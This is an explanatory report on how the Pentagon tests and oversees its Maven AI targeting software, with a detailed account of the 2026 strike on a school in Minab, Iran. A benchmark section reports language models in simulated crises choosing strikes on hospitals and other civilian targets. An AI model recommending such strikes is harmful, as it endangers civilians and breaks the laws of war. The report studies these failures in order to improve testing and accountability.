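Chiulli's review of NGC2 dealt with security. The Pentagon has other ways to check whether software works, whether its use is lawful and whether soldiers can operate it. Maven is unusual because it grew out of a prototype, and tens of thousands of people were using it before the Pentagon settled its formal status.

Every combatant command already had Maven when Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon in March 2026 to make it a programme of record, an acquisition programme with its own continuing place in the budget. He promised "stable funding and resourcing" in his memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

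Making Maven a programme of record was a decision about money and management, and it doesn't certify that Maven's labels are right. It could make testing easier, though, because programmes of record have set benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance, according to Pentagon briefing documents summarised in GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Without a performance benchmark, a tester who finds that the software misses 12% of vehicles can't say whether it has passed.

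### Six checks and a farm trailer

Suppose an image model labels a farm trailer "artillery", as in the earlier example. The table shows how each kind of check might reveal the error.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model test on withheld images | The model often takes trailers for guns | Whether an analyst would notice |
| Developmental test | The label changes or moves between the model and the map | How a tired staff reacts to the label |
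| Security review | An intruder could alter the label | A wrong label that nobody has tampered with |
| Operational test | The staff plan a strike on the trailer | Mistakes too rare to turn up in a few days |
| Legal review | The procedure allows a strike without a second look | How often the model is wrong |
| User training | Operators don't know how to open the original image | Faults the instructors don't know about |

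Developers train an image model on one set of pictures and tune it on another. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI, also requires an independent set that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. If developers knew the pictures in advance, they could adjust the model until it did well on them and learn little about how it would do on others.

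The choice of score matters too. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, and this can make a useless model look almost as good as a fairly good one. Suppose testers divide a satellite image into 10,000 squares, of which 100 contain a vehicle. A model that never finds anything is right about the 9,900 empty squares, so its accuracy is 99%. A second model marks 120 squares and finds 90 of the vehicles. It wrongly marks 30 empty squares and misses 10 vehicles, so its accuracy is 99.6%.

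The manual therefore also calls for recall and precision. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The useful model has 90% recall and 75% precision, while the useless one has zero recall.

Developmental tests check whether a system can meet its design requirements (Defense Science Board 2024). In an operational test, ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions, and independent testers judge the result. Maven could meet a requirement to display detections within a minute and still fail in a headquarters, for example because analysts see so many detections that they stop opening the images. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures may not match operational performance (CNAS 2025).

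### Eighteen months to get permission

Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authority to operate, which is formal permission granted after a security review. Reviewers can find weak access controls, missing logs and flaws in the code, as the Army's reviewer did with NGC2. A model can still pass this review if it misidentifies objects, for example by mistaking every trailer for a gun.

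Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the September 2026 conference in Washington that this approval and the interim permission to test were bottlenecks. He estimated that getting from a call for proposals to an authority to operate could take 18 months, according to Defense One. His office is trying out AI to shorten the process.

A language model that took 18 months to approve would be badly out of date, since OpenAI replaced its leading model after about two months in autumn 2026. Faster approval might make the system less safe if testers spend less time looking for flaws, but not if the time is saved only by drafting the paperwork faster.

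### Lawyers and an eight-hour course

In a legal review, lawyers assess whether the intended use of a weapon would comply with the law of war, including the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. A lawyer can check whether Maven's procedures require somebody to look for a nearby hospital, but she needs the testers' error rates, including those for hospitals specifically, to know how often the software fails to show one.

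Training is the last check before a soldier uses the software. In March 2026 the Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to Stenson. Future trainers had received a week of instruction in February. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said Maven was "being fielded so fast" that the Army needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The military already had about 50,000 Maven users in January, by Mazol's count.

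Eight hours of training is probably enough to learn the map and the main tools. The Army's announcement describes practical use and faster decisions, but not lessons on how the models fail. An instructor could cover some of that in an hour by showing the class 30 labelled images, six with wrong labels, and explaining what the six had in common.

The Army's staff college plans to add Maven to its core curriculum, which will give officers more time with it. The Army is also preparing a course for people who want to build their own tools in Maven without much programming. These tools will need testing too, because a filter that a staff officer builds can hide a report, as can a fault in Palantir's code.

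### Rules for image models but not for chatbots

The Pentagon's manual, which took effect in December 2024, defines an AI-enabled system as any software or tool that works wholly or partly through AI. That seems to include Maven, but another clause describes the covered systems as enabling "autonomous decision-making", so someone could argue that software that only advises is exempt.

The manual's test procedures cover much more than the model. Testers have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They also have to consider the consequences of errors, try attacks meant to fool the AI, and watch for drift, a change in incoming data that makes a model less reliable. If the model performs badly after fielding, testers are supposed to support ways of returning to an earlier version.

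But the manual does not apply to generative AI, the category that includes language models, until suitable test procedures mature. It covers the models that draw boxes in Maven, but not the assistants that answer officers' questions and propose courses of action. It does tell testers to plan for hallucinations, but doesn't explain how to measure them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage of testing.

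Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't cover decision-support software. Under the manual, test plans should satisfy the directive only "when applicable". A language model that drafts a strike plan for a commander falls outside both documents, though general rules on testing and security still apply to the system it runs in.

The exclusion is understandable, since there is no agreed method for testing such models in a headquarters, but the Pentagon still put them into use. The rules may soon change, because DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, announced in March 2026 that it would work with its partners to overhaul its test policy and manuals.

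### No public operational test of Maven

DOT&E reports every year on the programmes it oversees. Neither its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) nor the fiscal 2025 report has a chapter on Maven among the Pentagon-wide programmes. No independent operational evaluation of Maven appears to be public, though a classified one may exist, or one of the services may have carried out its own.

The test office has also evaluated similar software. In May 2025, it published a report on a medical common operating picture, based on operational testing in 2024, according to DOT&E's *Joint Operational Medicine Information Systems (JOMIS)*.

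The office also follows the Global Command and Control System – Joint, an older command system. In fiscal 2023 the programme fielded a new version that lacked some capabilities of the one already in use. DOT&E's *Global Command & Control System* reports that a fuller version was not ready for its operational test in fiscal 2024, which delayed the results by a year. The public can therefore learn more about the older system's problems than about Maven's.

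In its 2024 report, DOT&E argued that dedicated operational tests alone are not enough to evaluate complex software and AI. It wanted to use data from the whole life of a system, including training, exercises and operations. Maven has plenty of such data, but someone independent has to collect and assess it.

### What GAO found about joint command

Maven is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors and headquarters. The Pentagon first described the plan as connecting every sensor to every shooter. For its April 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely saw the original idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

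In October 2024 the Pentagon replaced it with a list of 12 functions, such as tracking targets and generating courses of action. GAO thought the list was clearer but didn't replace the framework the plan still lacked. Officials at several combatant commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed to the plan.

The auditors also recorded some successes. US Central Command told them that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The Pentagon runs these experiments about every three months, on operational networks with live data. In another case, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office connected two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed course of action. Before that, they compared documents and slides by hand.

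The 18th Airborne Corps, which ran Scarlet Dragon, told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation. Officials believed that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day. Only the first figure comes from actual operations, and GAO gives no error rate for either.

These experiments are useful, but the people who run them are also developing the tools. Corps officials told GAO that other units would struggle to copy their method because nobody had written formal guidelines for it.

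Officials from several organisations also worried about becoming dependent on the supplier of an AI software suite, which GAO does not name, used in the experiments. Such dependence could make testing harder, because testers need access to the developer's training data and models under the Pentagon's manual, and a supplier that is hard to replace has less reason to share them.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share its lessons and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes could serve the same purpose once it matured. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in February 2026.

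### A test office with a third of its staff

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the effects, which GAO studied a year later. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts, little more than a third of the old total.

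The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152 (POGO). Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of their tests.

The office lost two directorates, one covering networked, space and missile-defence systems and the other covering policy and emerging technologies. Both sound relevant to software like Maven. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office, so it may still be able to examine whether an intruder could enter a command network. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, often outside their own field.

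These figures come from GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The auditors identified a risk that faults would go undetected, but they did not identify any system that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

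Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he also gave a military reason for moving faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If war comes while a unit is waiting three years for well-tested software, it has to fight with its old tools, which may be worse. This is a reasonable argument for Maven, given how badly the old spreadsheets and slides performed. But somebody has to measure whether the new software reduces operational risk, and the office best placed to do that has lost most of its staff.

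Congress has not reversed the cuts, but an explanatory statement with the 2026 appropriations act gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May 2026 the office had not done so. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider adding one type of rapid acquisition programme to the office's legal mandate. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 of those programmes.

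The Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth in August 2026 to restore what he had cut.

By then the results had also become harder to find. On 30 July DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is real, but anyone who knew the addresses could still open the documents on the site in mid-August. DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated 2 July, opens only with a government access card, so the public can't check whether Maven is on it.

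### Why one test is not enough

Software may change within a month of passing a test, while a tank stays much the same. The 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that it had developed 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment, or about one every five days. If testers had taken two months to evaluate one version and write their report, the Corps would have developed about a dozen more updates by the time they finished.

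Because retesting everything after each update would be impractical, testers can rerun a set of automatic tests every time and bring in a full crew only after a major change, such as a new model or a move to a new region. The manual similarly calls for as much test automation as possible and for criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. In a separate review, GAO recommended test plans that change along with the product and agreements on how users will give feedback. The Pentagon accepted most of GAO's 13 recommendations at least in part, but rejected the recommendation that the Navy adopt such agreements.

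Test results from one region may not hold in another. If testers check 300 detections from one desert and find no mistakes, the true error rate there could still be as high as about 1%. To get the same assurance for every combination of five regions and three seasons, they would need to check 4,500 detections, and they would have to start again after replacing the model. They also need to know what was really on the ground in every picture, which is much easier at a training range than in enemy territory.

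The hardest thing to measure is how people and software perform together. Suppose a model produces 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and an analyst catches 60 of the errors. The commander receives 40 wrong labels. The developers then halve the model's errors to 50, but the analyst sees fewer mistakes, trusts the model more and catches only 10. The commander still receives 40 wrong labels, although a test of the model alone would show half as many errors.

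### A benchmark for language models in war

Universities have begun some of the language-model testing that the manual leaves out. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises to see which targets three widely available models would choose. In each simulation, six copies of the same model played six invented countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike.

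Five of the strikes were on military targets and five on civilian ones, such as hospitals and refugee camps. The other five were on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. An attack on a dual-use target can be lawful, depending on the target's military use and the expected civilian harm. Drinkall treated any choice of a civilian target as a breach of the principle of distinction.

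| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even the worst model picked a civilian target in fewer than 2% of them. A headquarters would still want to know that, since even one attack on a hospital is unacceptable. The gap between LLaMA and Gemini in civilian strikes was statistically significant, but the differences in dual-use strikes were not.

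Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty score based on three past attacks. The scores ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test in which the model produces only one plan would not show this change.

Changing only the region had less effect than changing the model, with some exceptions. For example, Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East version than in the South China Sea version of the same crisis.

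The study doesn't show that Maven's assistants would recommend bombing a hospital. The models played governments instead of advising a commander, and nobody reviewed their choices. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall acknowledges this problem and the lack of a human comparison. None of the three models tested had military training or Maven's controls, and newer models have replaced them all.

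The method is more useful than the scores. The Pentagon could give every candidate model the same scenarios, using its own rules of engagement, and have officers play them too. It had a good opportunity to do this in 2026, when it replaced Claude in Maven.

### A test a headquarters could run

A fair trial of Maven would compare crews using it with crews using their old tools. Twelve crews could each fight two simulated battles of similar difficulty, one with Maven and one without. Half would start with Maven, so that practice would not favour either method. Practice may have favoured one method in the Air Force's DASH experiments. Independent testers would know the true position and identity of every object.

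| Measure | How to obtain it | A result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | Share of enemy vehicles that never appear on the map | Far more misses under trees than in the open |
| False detections | Share of enemy symbols with no such vehicle behind them | The same kind of trailer becomes a gun every time |
| Data age | Time between the last observation and the decision based on it | A crew attacks an old position that looked current |
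| Time to correct a planted error | Minutes until every map and summary is right | The map is right, but a summary repeats the mistake |
| Decision quality | Scores from judges who don't know which tools the crew used | Crews decide faster but no better |

The testers might plant ten errors in each battle, such as a school bus labelled as a missile launcher or a fuel figure from the day before. They should report the errors that nobody found separately from the time taken to correct the others. If a crew corrects six errors in an average of eight minutes and never notices the other four, reporting only the average would make the result look much better than it was.

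With 120 planted errors for each method, the trial could show a difference between crews that catch half of the errors and crews that catch 80%, but it could not reliably distinguish a 95% catch rate from a 97% one. It also would not reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 reports, which is one reason to keep collecting data after the system is in use.

With crews of 20 and one-day battles, the trial would take 480 person-days, plus the testers' time. The Army already holds the Scarlet Dragon exercise several times a year and could add the trial to one of them. The Pentagon could then publish the overall error rates and keep the details secret. An enemy would gain little from learning that Maven misses 12% of vehicles, but a lot from learning which kind of camouflage hides them.

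## The strike on the school in Minab

The Pentagon had published no trial of this kind when it first used Maven in a major war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab that day.

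Most accounts trace the strike to an old entry in a target database, which records the location, description and last review date of each site that US forces may attack. The strike apparently hit the intended building. Planners had it on file as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but a fence had separated it from the base for about ten years.

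### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. When the war began, the staff announced that the school was closing and called parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there before the strike.

Airwars (2026) collects accounts of the attack from survivors and relatives. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and the principal phoned parents, and that the second missile then struck the same area. They could hardly have done all that in under a minute, so either the gap was longer than Zakeri remembered or there was another missile.

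Iran's Education Ministry reported three strikes on the school. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, reported only "at least one" US missile. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring military compound, so people at the school could easily have mistaken an explosion next door for another strike on the school. The time of the attack is also uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put it at around 10:45, half an hour earlier than the teacher did.

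There is much less doubt about who carried out the strike. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* quotes Joseph Dempsey, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who identified the weapon as a type of Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, though he did not rule out a previously unknown missile. Neither Israel nor Iran has anything similar. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes with a red diamond at Minab. Three days later President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it.

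### Why the death tolls differ

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media | 168 in some reports, 182 in others | "Most", or 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | At least 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The early totals were rough because the explosions left many bodies in pieces. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said relatives and doctors at first could not identify about 40% of them. In April, after DNA tests, the prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156. The new total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus.

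Some news reports still say the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults. That total, 182, is higher than any later investigation found. Someone may have mistaken the earlier total of 168 deaths for the number of children.

*Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Coverage of the mission's findings often gives slightly higher figures of 157 dead and 123 children, as in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), but these match Airwars's count. Airwars lists each of the 157 by name. An older passage on the same page gives a minimum of 152, from before its researchers had found independent sources for the rest.

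The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex and housing in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. US Central Command denies responsibility for that strike. Some headlines combine the deaths in Minab and Lamerd. The Associated Press gives a total of 178, while *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026) gives 177, possibly because it leaves out the fetus.

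### A school on the ground and a naval base on file

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells a CNN investigation. The target database kept the older description. A separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but nobody transferred its findings to the database.

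Bloomberg's sources said that in 2019 an intelligence employee checking possible future targets marked the building as a school, although the database listed it as an Iranian navy facility. The database entry stayed the same, according to *Bloomberg узнал причину удара США по школе для девочек в Иране*, a summary of that reporting by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва.

If both accounts are right, the United States had known for years that the building was a school, but the information was not where it was needed. This failure differs from those on the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries because people had about seven years after the analyst's note to find the mistake, rather than minutes.

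They may not have looked because Iran's navy had not been a priority. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The navy became a top target only with this war. US forces then had to find many naval targets quickly, using files that few people had recently had reason to open.

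A member of the public could have found the mistake. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been online for years. A program that compared each target's coordinates with published lists of schools and hospitals would probably have flagged it in seconds. Such lists have gaps, and some armies do hide weapons in schools, so a match would not have settled whether a target was valid, but an analyst could have used it to decide which images to check first.

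### The alerts and "expediency"

US forces added hundreds of sites to their lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. It is unclear whether the school was one of these or had been on a list for years.

The Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports their view that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

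An alert of this kind does not need AI, because a program only has to compare the date of the last review with today's date. But commanders could start to ignore it if it appeared on too many targets. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the alert, a commander who stopped for every one would have to cancel more than half of the opening attack. He could not tell from the alert that one site was a school and another a radar station that had stood in the same field since 2010. He might reasonably, and probably correctly, conclude that most of the old entries were still accurate.

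Judged by date alone, the Minab entry was one of many. A better alert would also have used the new fence, the analyst's note and the school's website, which would have put the entry near the top of a list for review. All three existed before the war but were in different systems, a problem that Maven's suppliers and buyers say it solves.

The platform could also have blocked the release of a target until somebody reviewed it. That would have frustrated commanders with a good reason to override the block, such as a missile launcher about to fire, so they would have needed a way to do so by recording a named officer and a written reason. The Marine Corps already asks for this when a commander overrides a calculated readiness rating, where the stakes are usually lower.

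As a hypothetical example, if the planners had 1,500 stored sites and an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare an old picture of each with a new one, the review would have taken 500 hours, or about one week for 13 people. Proper target development involves much more than comparing two pictures, but this comparison would have shown the fence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review. Without one, people who had only the outdated file and a current image would have had little reason to doubt the file's description of the building.

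### What Maven and Claude did

Claude was still part of Maven when the war began, but what either contributed to the choice of this particular building is unclear.

The strongest claim against the software comes from Bloomberg's September 2026 report, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline overstates this finding, since AI was one of four causes. Erfan also writes that investigators were concerned that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

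If Maven did put the school on a list of recommended targets, it could have done so without malfunctioning. A program that ranks stored sites by military importance will rank a site described as a "naval facility" highly, which would be sensible if the description were true. An officer who saw the old entry recommended in February 2026 could easily assume that someone had looked at the building that month.

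Claude probably played a smaller part. The New York Times reports that the model "does not directly create targets", but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame. A language model could cause this kind of error by leaving an analyst's doubts out of a summary, but no published account describes that happening here.

Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI. Newswav's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150* quotes Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thought an AI error was possible but said a human analyst "could have absolutely made the mistake" of adding the school to the list. His point is reasonable, since armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old files long before Maven. But even if a person approved the target, a list compiled by the software could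 still have influenced that decision.

Maven's image recognition is unlikely to have caused the strike, because even a perfect model would only have recognised a two-storey building. To identify it as a school, someone had to notice the fence, look at the yard on a school day, or read the website. The system's low accuracy is a serious concern when it is used to find objects such as tanks. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times.

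The table takes the reported steps in order.

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| The school gets its own fence and entrance, by 2016 | Regular comparison of new and old images | A surveillance tool noticed; accounts do not describe how it worked |
| An analyst notes the school in 2019 | A rule that suspends a target when an analyst questions it | None reported |
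| The platform warns of old data | A block on approval until someone reviews the entry | None needed |
| Commanders approve the target | A second officer who has to look at a recent image | None in the approval itself |
| Planners choose targets and weapons | A search for schools and hospitals near each aim point | Maven helped in the campaign; its role in this target is disputed |

### Old data, haste, staff cuts or too much trust

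Of the four suggested causes, only the old database entry was almost certainly necessary for the strike. If the database had listed the building as a school, neither haste nor trust in Maven would have made it a target. The evidence for this cause is also the best, because the fence is visible in publicly available satellite images.

Haste explains why the entry was not corrected at the last opportunity. Military planners often have good reason to hurry, because a target such as a missile launcher may move, but a school building cannot. The United States also chose when to start the war, and could have checked its fixed targets before that date. Attacking many sites at once on the first day does have military value, because an enemy who survives it can move his ships and disperse his commanders, but this does not explain why nobody could have checked the sites a month earlier.

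The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting until 2025, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon set up the centre only in 2023, so the cuts cannot explain why the entry was wrong in 2016 or why nobody acted on the analyst's note in 2019. They may explain why nobody caught the mistake in 2026, because by then the centre had lost many of the staff whose job was to ask about schools. How much difference those staff would have made depends on whether the commanders who bypassed the alerts would have listened to them.

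Of the proposed causes, trust in Maven has the least public evidence, because the claim rests on unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can read. It is also hard to reconcile with the account that commanders overrode the system's warnings, as they reportedly did. Both could be true, since an officer can ignore a routine warning about dates and still trust a ranked list, particularly if he asked for the list and the warning hinders his work.

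Haste and old data seem to account for most of what went wrong. Maven probably mattered more because it increased the number of targets a headquarters could handle than because of its output about this one. A staff that can prepare only 100 targets a day has to leave most of its old files unused, but if software raises that to 1,000, the staff can use them all. Every outdated entry then becomes dangerous unless people check the files as fast as the software prepares targets.

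### Official findings and unnamed officials

The US government has confirmed very little of this account. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said on 19 May that the attack on the school "correlated" with US strikes, which is about the closest the military has come to an admission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Nobody in the government has publicly described the database entry, the analyst's note or the alerts.

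Those details come from unnamed sources, although several news organisations reported much the same thing. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had put the United States at fault. The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg each reported that the intelligence was outdated. Their agreement makes the details more credible, but the same few officials could have spoken to all of them.

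The sources also have their own interests. CNN's account that commanders bypassed an intelligence warning reflects well on intelligence analysts. Another US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers, which shifts some of the blame away from the commanders of 2026. Nearly everyone except the suppliers would benefit from blaming AI. These interests don't make the accounts false, and the accounts are reasonably consistent with each other, but the published report will probably distribute the blame differently.

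### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, as Human Rights Watch points out, but they do not forbid every mistake. Human Rights Watch also cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA data.

Much therefore depends on which precautions were feasible. A patrol under fire can't study old satellite images, but Central Command was planning an attack on a fixed building and had recent images, an existing note about the school and apparently an alert. Amnesty International concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions, which it calls a serious breach of international humanitarian law. This conclusion seems hard to rebut on the facts reported so far, unless the Pentagon shows that it lacked the means to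 review so many targets, and even then it could have attacked fewer.

The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if they are unsure. A lawyer for the commanders could argue that they had no doubt about this building, only a general warning that the files were old. The reply would be that such a warning is meant to make commanders doubt each file.

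The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack", and called the school "clearly identifiable", according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) describes how the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The mission believed US forces had aimed at the school building itself.

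That finding does not mean the planners knew the building was full of children. The accounts of an old database entry describe planners who aimed at the building on purpose without knowing this. An attack can also be indiscriminate in law even if the missile goes where its planners sent it. The legal test is whether the attacker directs the attack at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon.

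Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the investigators' view that US forces acted recklessly. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, unlike negligence, where the person should have known of the risk but did not. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court.

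The design of the software could therefore decide whether the failure was legally reckless or negligent. If a commander read "last reviewed ten years ago" beside the Minab entry and clicked past it, the case for recklessness is fairly strong. If the warning sat behind a tab that nobody on his staff opened, the failure looks more like negligence, some of it by whoever designed the screen. To establish which happened, investigators need a log of the warnings the software showed each user and what the user did next. The early version of the Army's NGC2 network kept no such log. It is not publicly known whether the target platform keeps one.

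The mission, which is not a court, based its findings on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also worked without the other side's evidence. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

### A finished report that nobody has published

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Their findings indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the satellite images and other intelligence to explain what happened. This review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, according to Cohen's sources, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

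A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have. The source thought Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The DIA's director lost his job afterwards. The official's argument for an independent investigator is sound, because Central Command and the DIA both had a part in the error, but it does not explain why the DIA's analysts could not have given the general evidence.

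The general submitted his findings in April. Central Command did not release them, and the US official said it needed to examine the failures further. Lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Asked whether he would release the report, Trump told Fox News that he would have to speak to the generals. He said old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report", and suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

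According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. A month after the elections, there was still no sign of publication. In 1988 the Pentagon released an unclassified version of Fogarty's report on the Vincennes within seven weeks.

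The delay matters for military operations as well as for the families and the politics. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the information from the investigators' interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. If the same database held other old entries, those commanders needed to know how this one had been missed. They could have received a one-page warning without any names.

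### Who answers for a wrong entry

Army doctrine makes the commander responsible, but the people who approved the strike relied on an entry that others had written, kept and failed to correct, so each group can blame another.

The DIA staff who maintained the database had the most time to correct the entry. They can say in their defense that their superiors told them to study missiles instead of the navy, and that the system warned users about old entries. The 2019 analyst seems to have done the right thing and may never have learned that it had no effect. An agency could fix that with little effort by assigning each target to a named person who must answer every objection within, say, 30 days, and by suspending the target if that person misses the deadline.

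If CNN's account is right, most of the blame should probably go to the commanders, who had the clearest warning and the last chance to stop the strike. They were also the only ones who could weigh the risk against the military gain. A commander who never saw the alert because his staff had dismissed it would be less to blame personally, but he would still have to explain why his staff thought that was acceptable. Hegseth and the White House set the date of the war and the size of the civilian-harm office, and neither decision appears in any target file.

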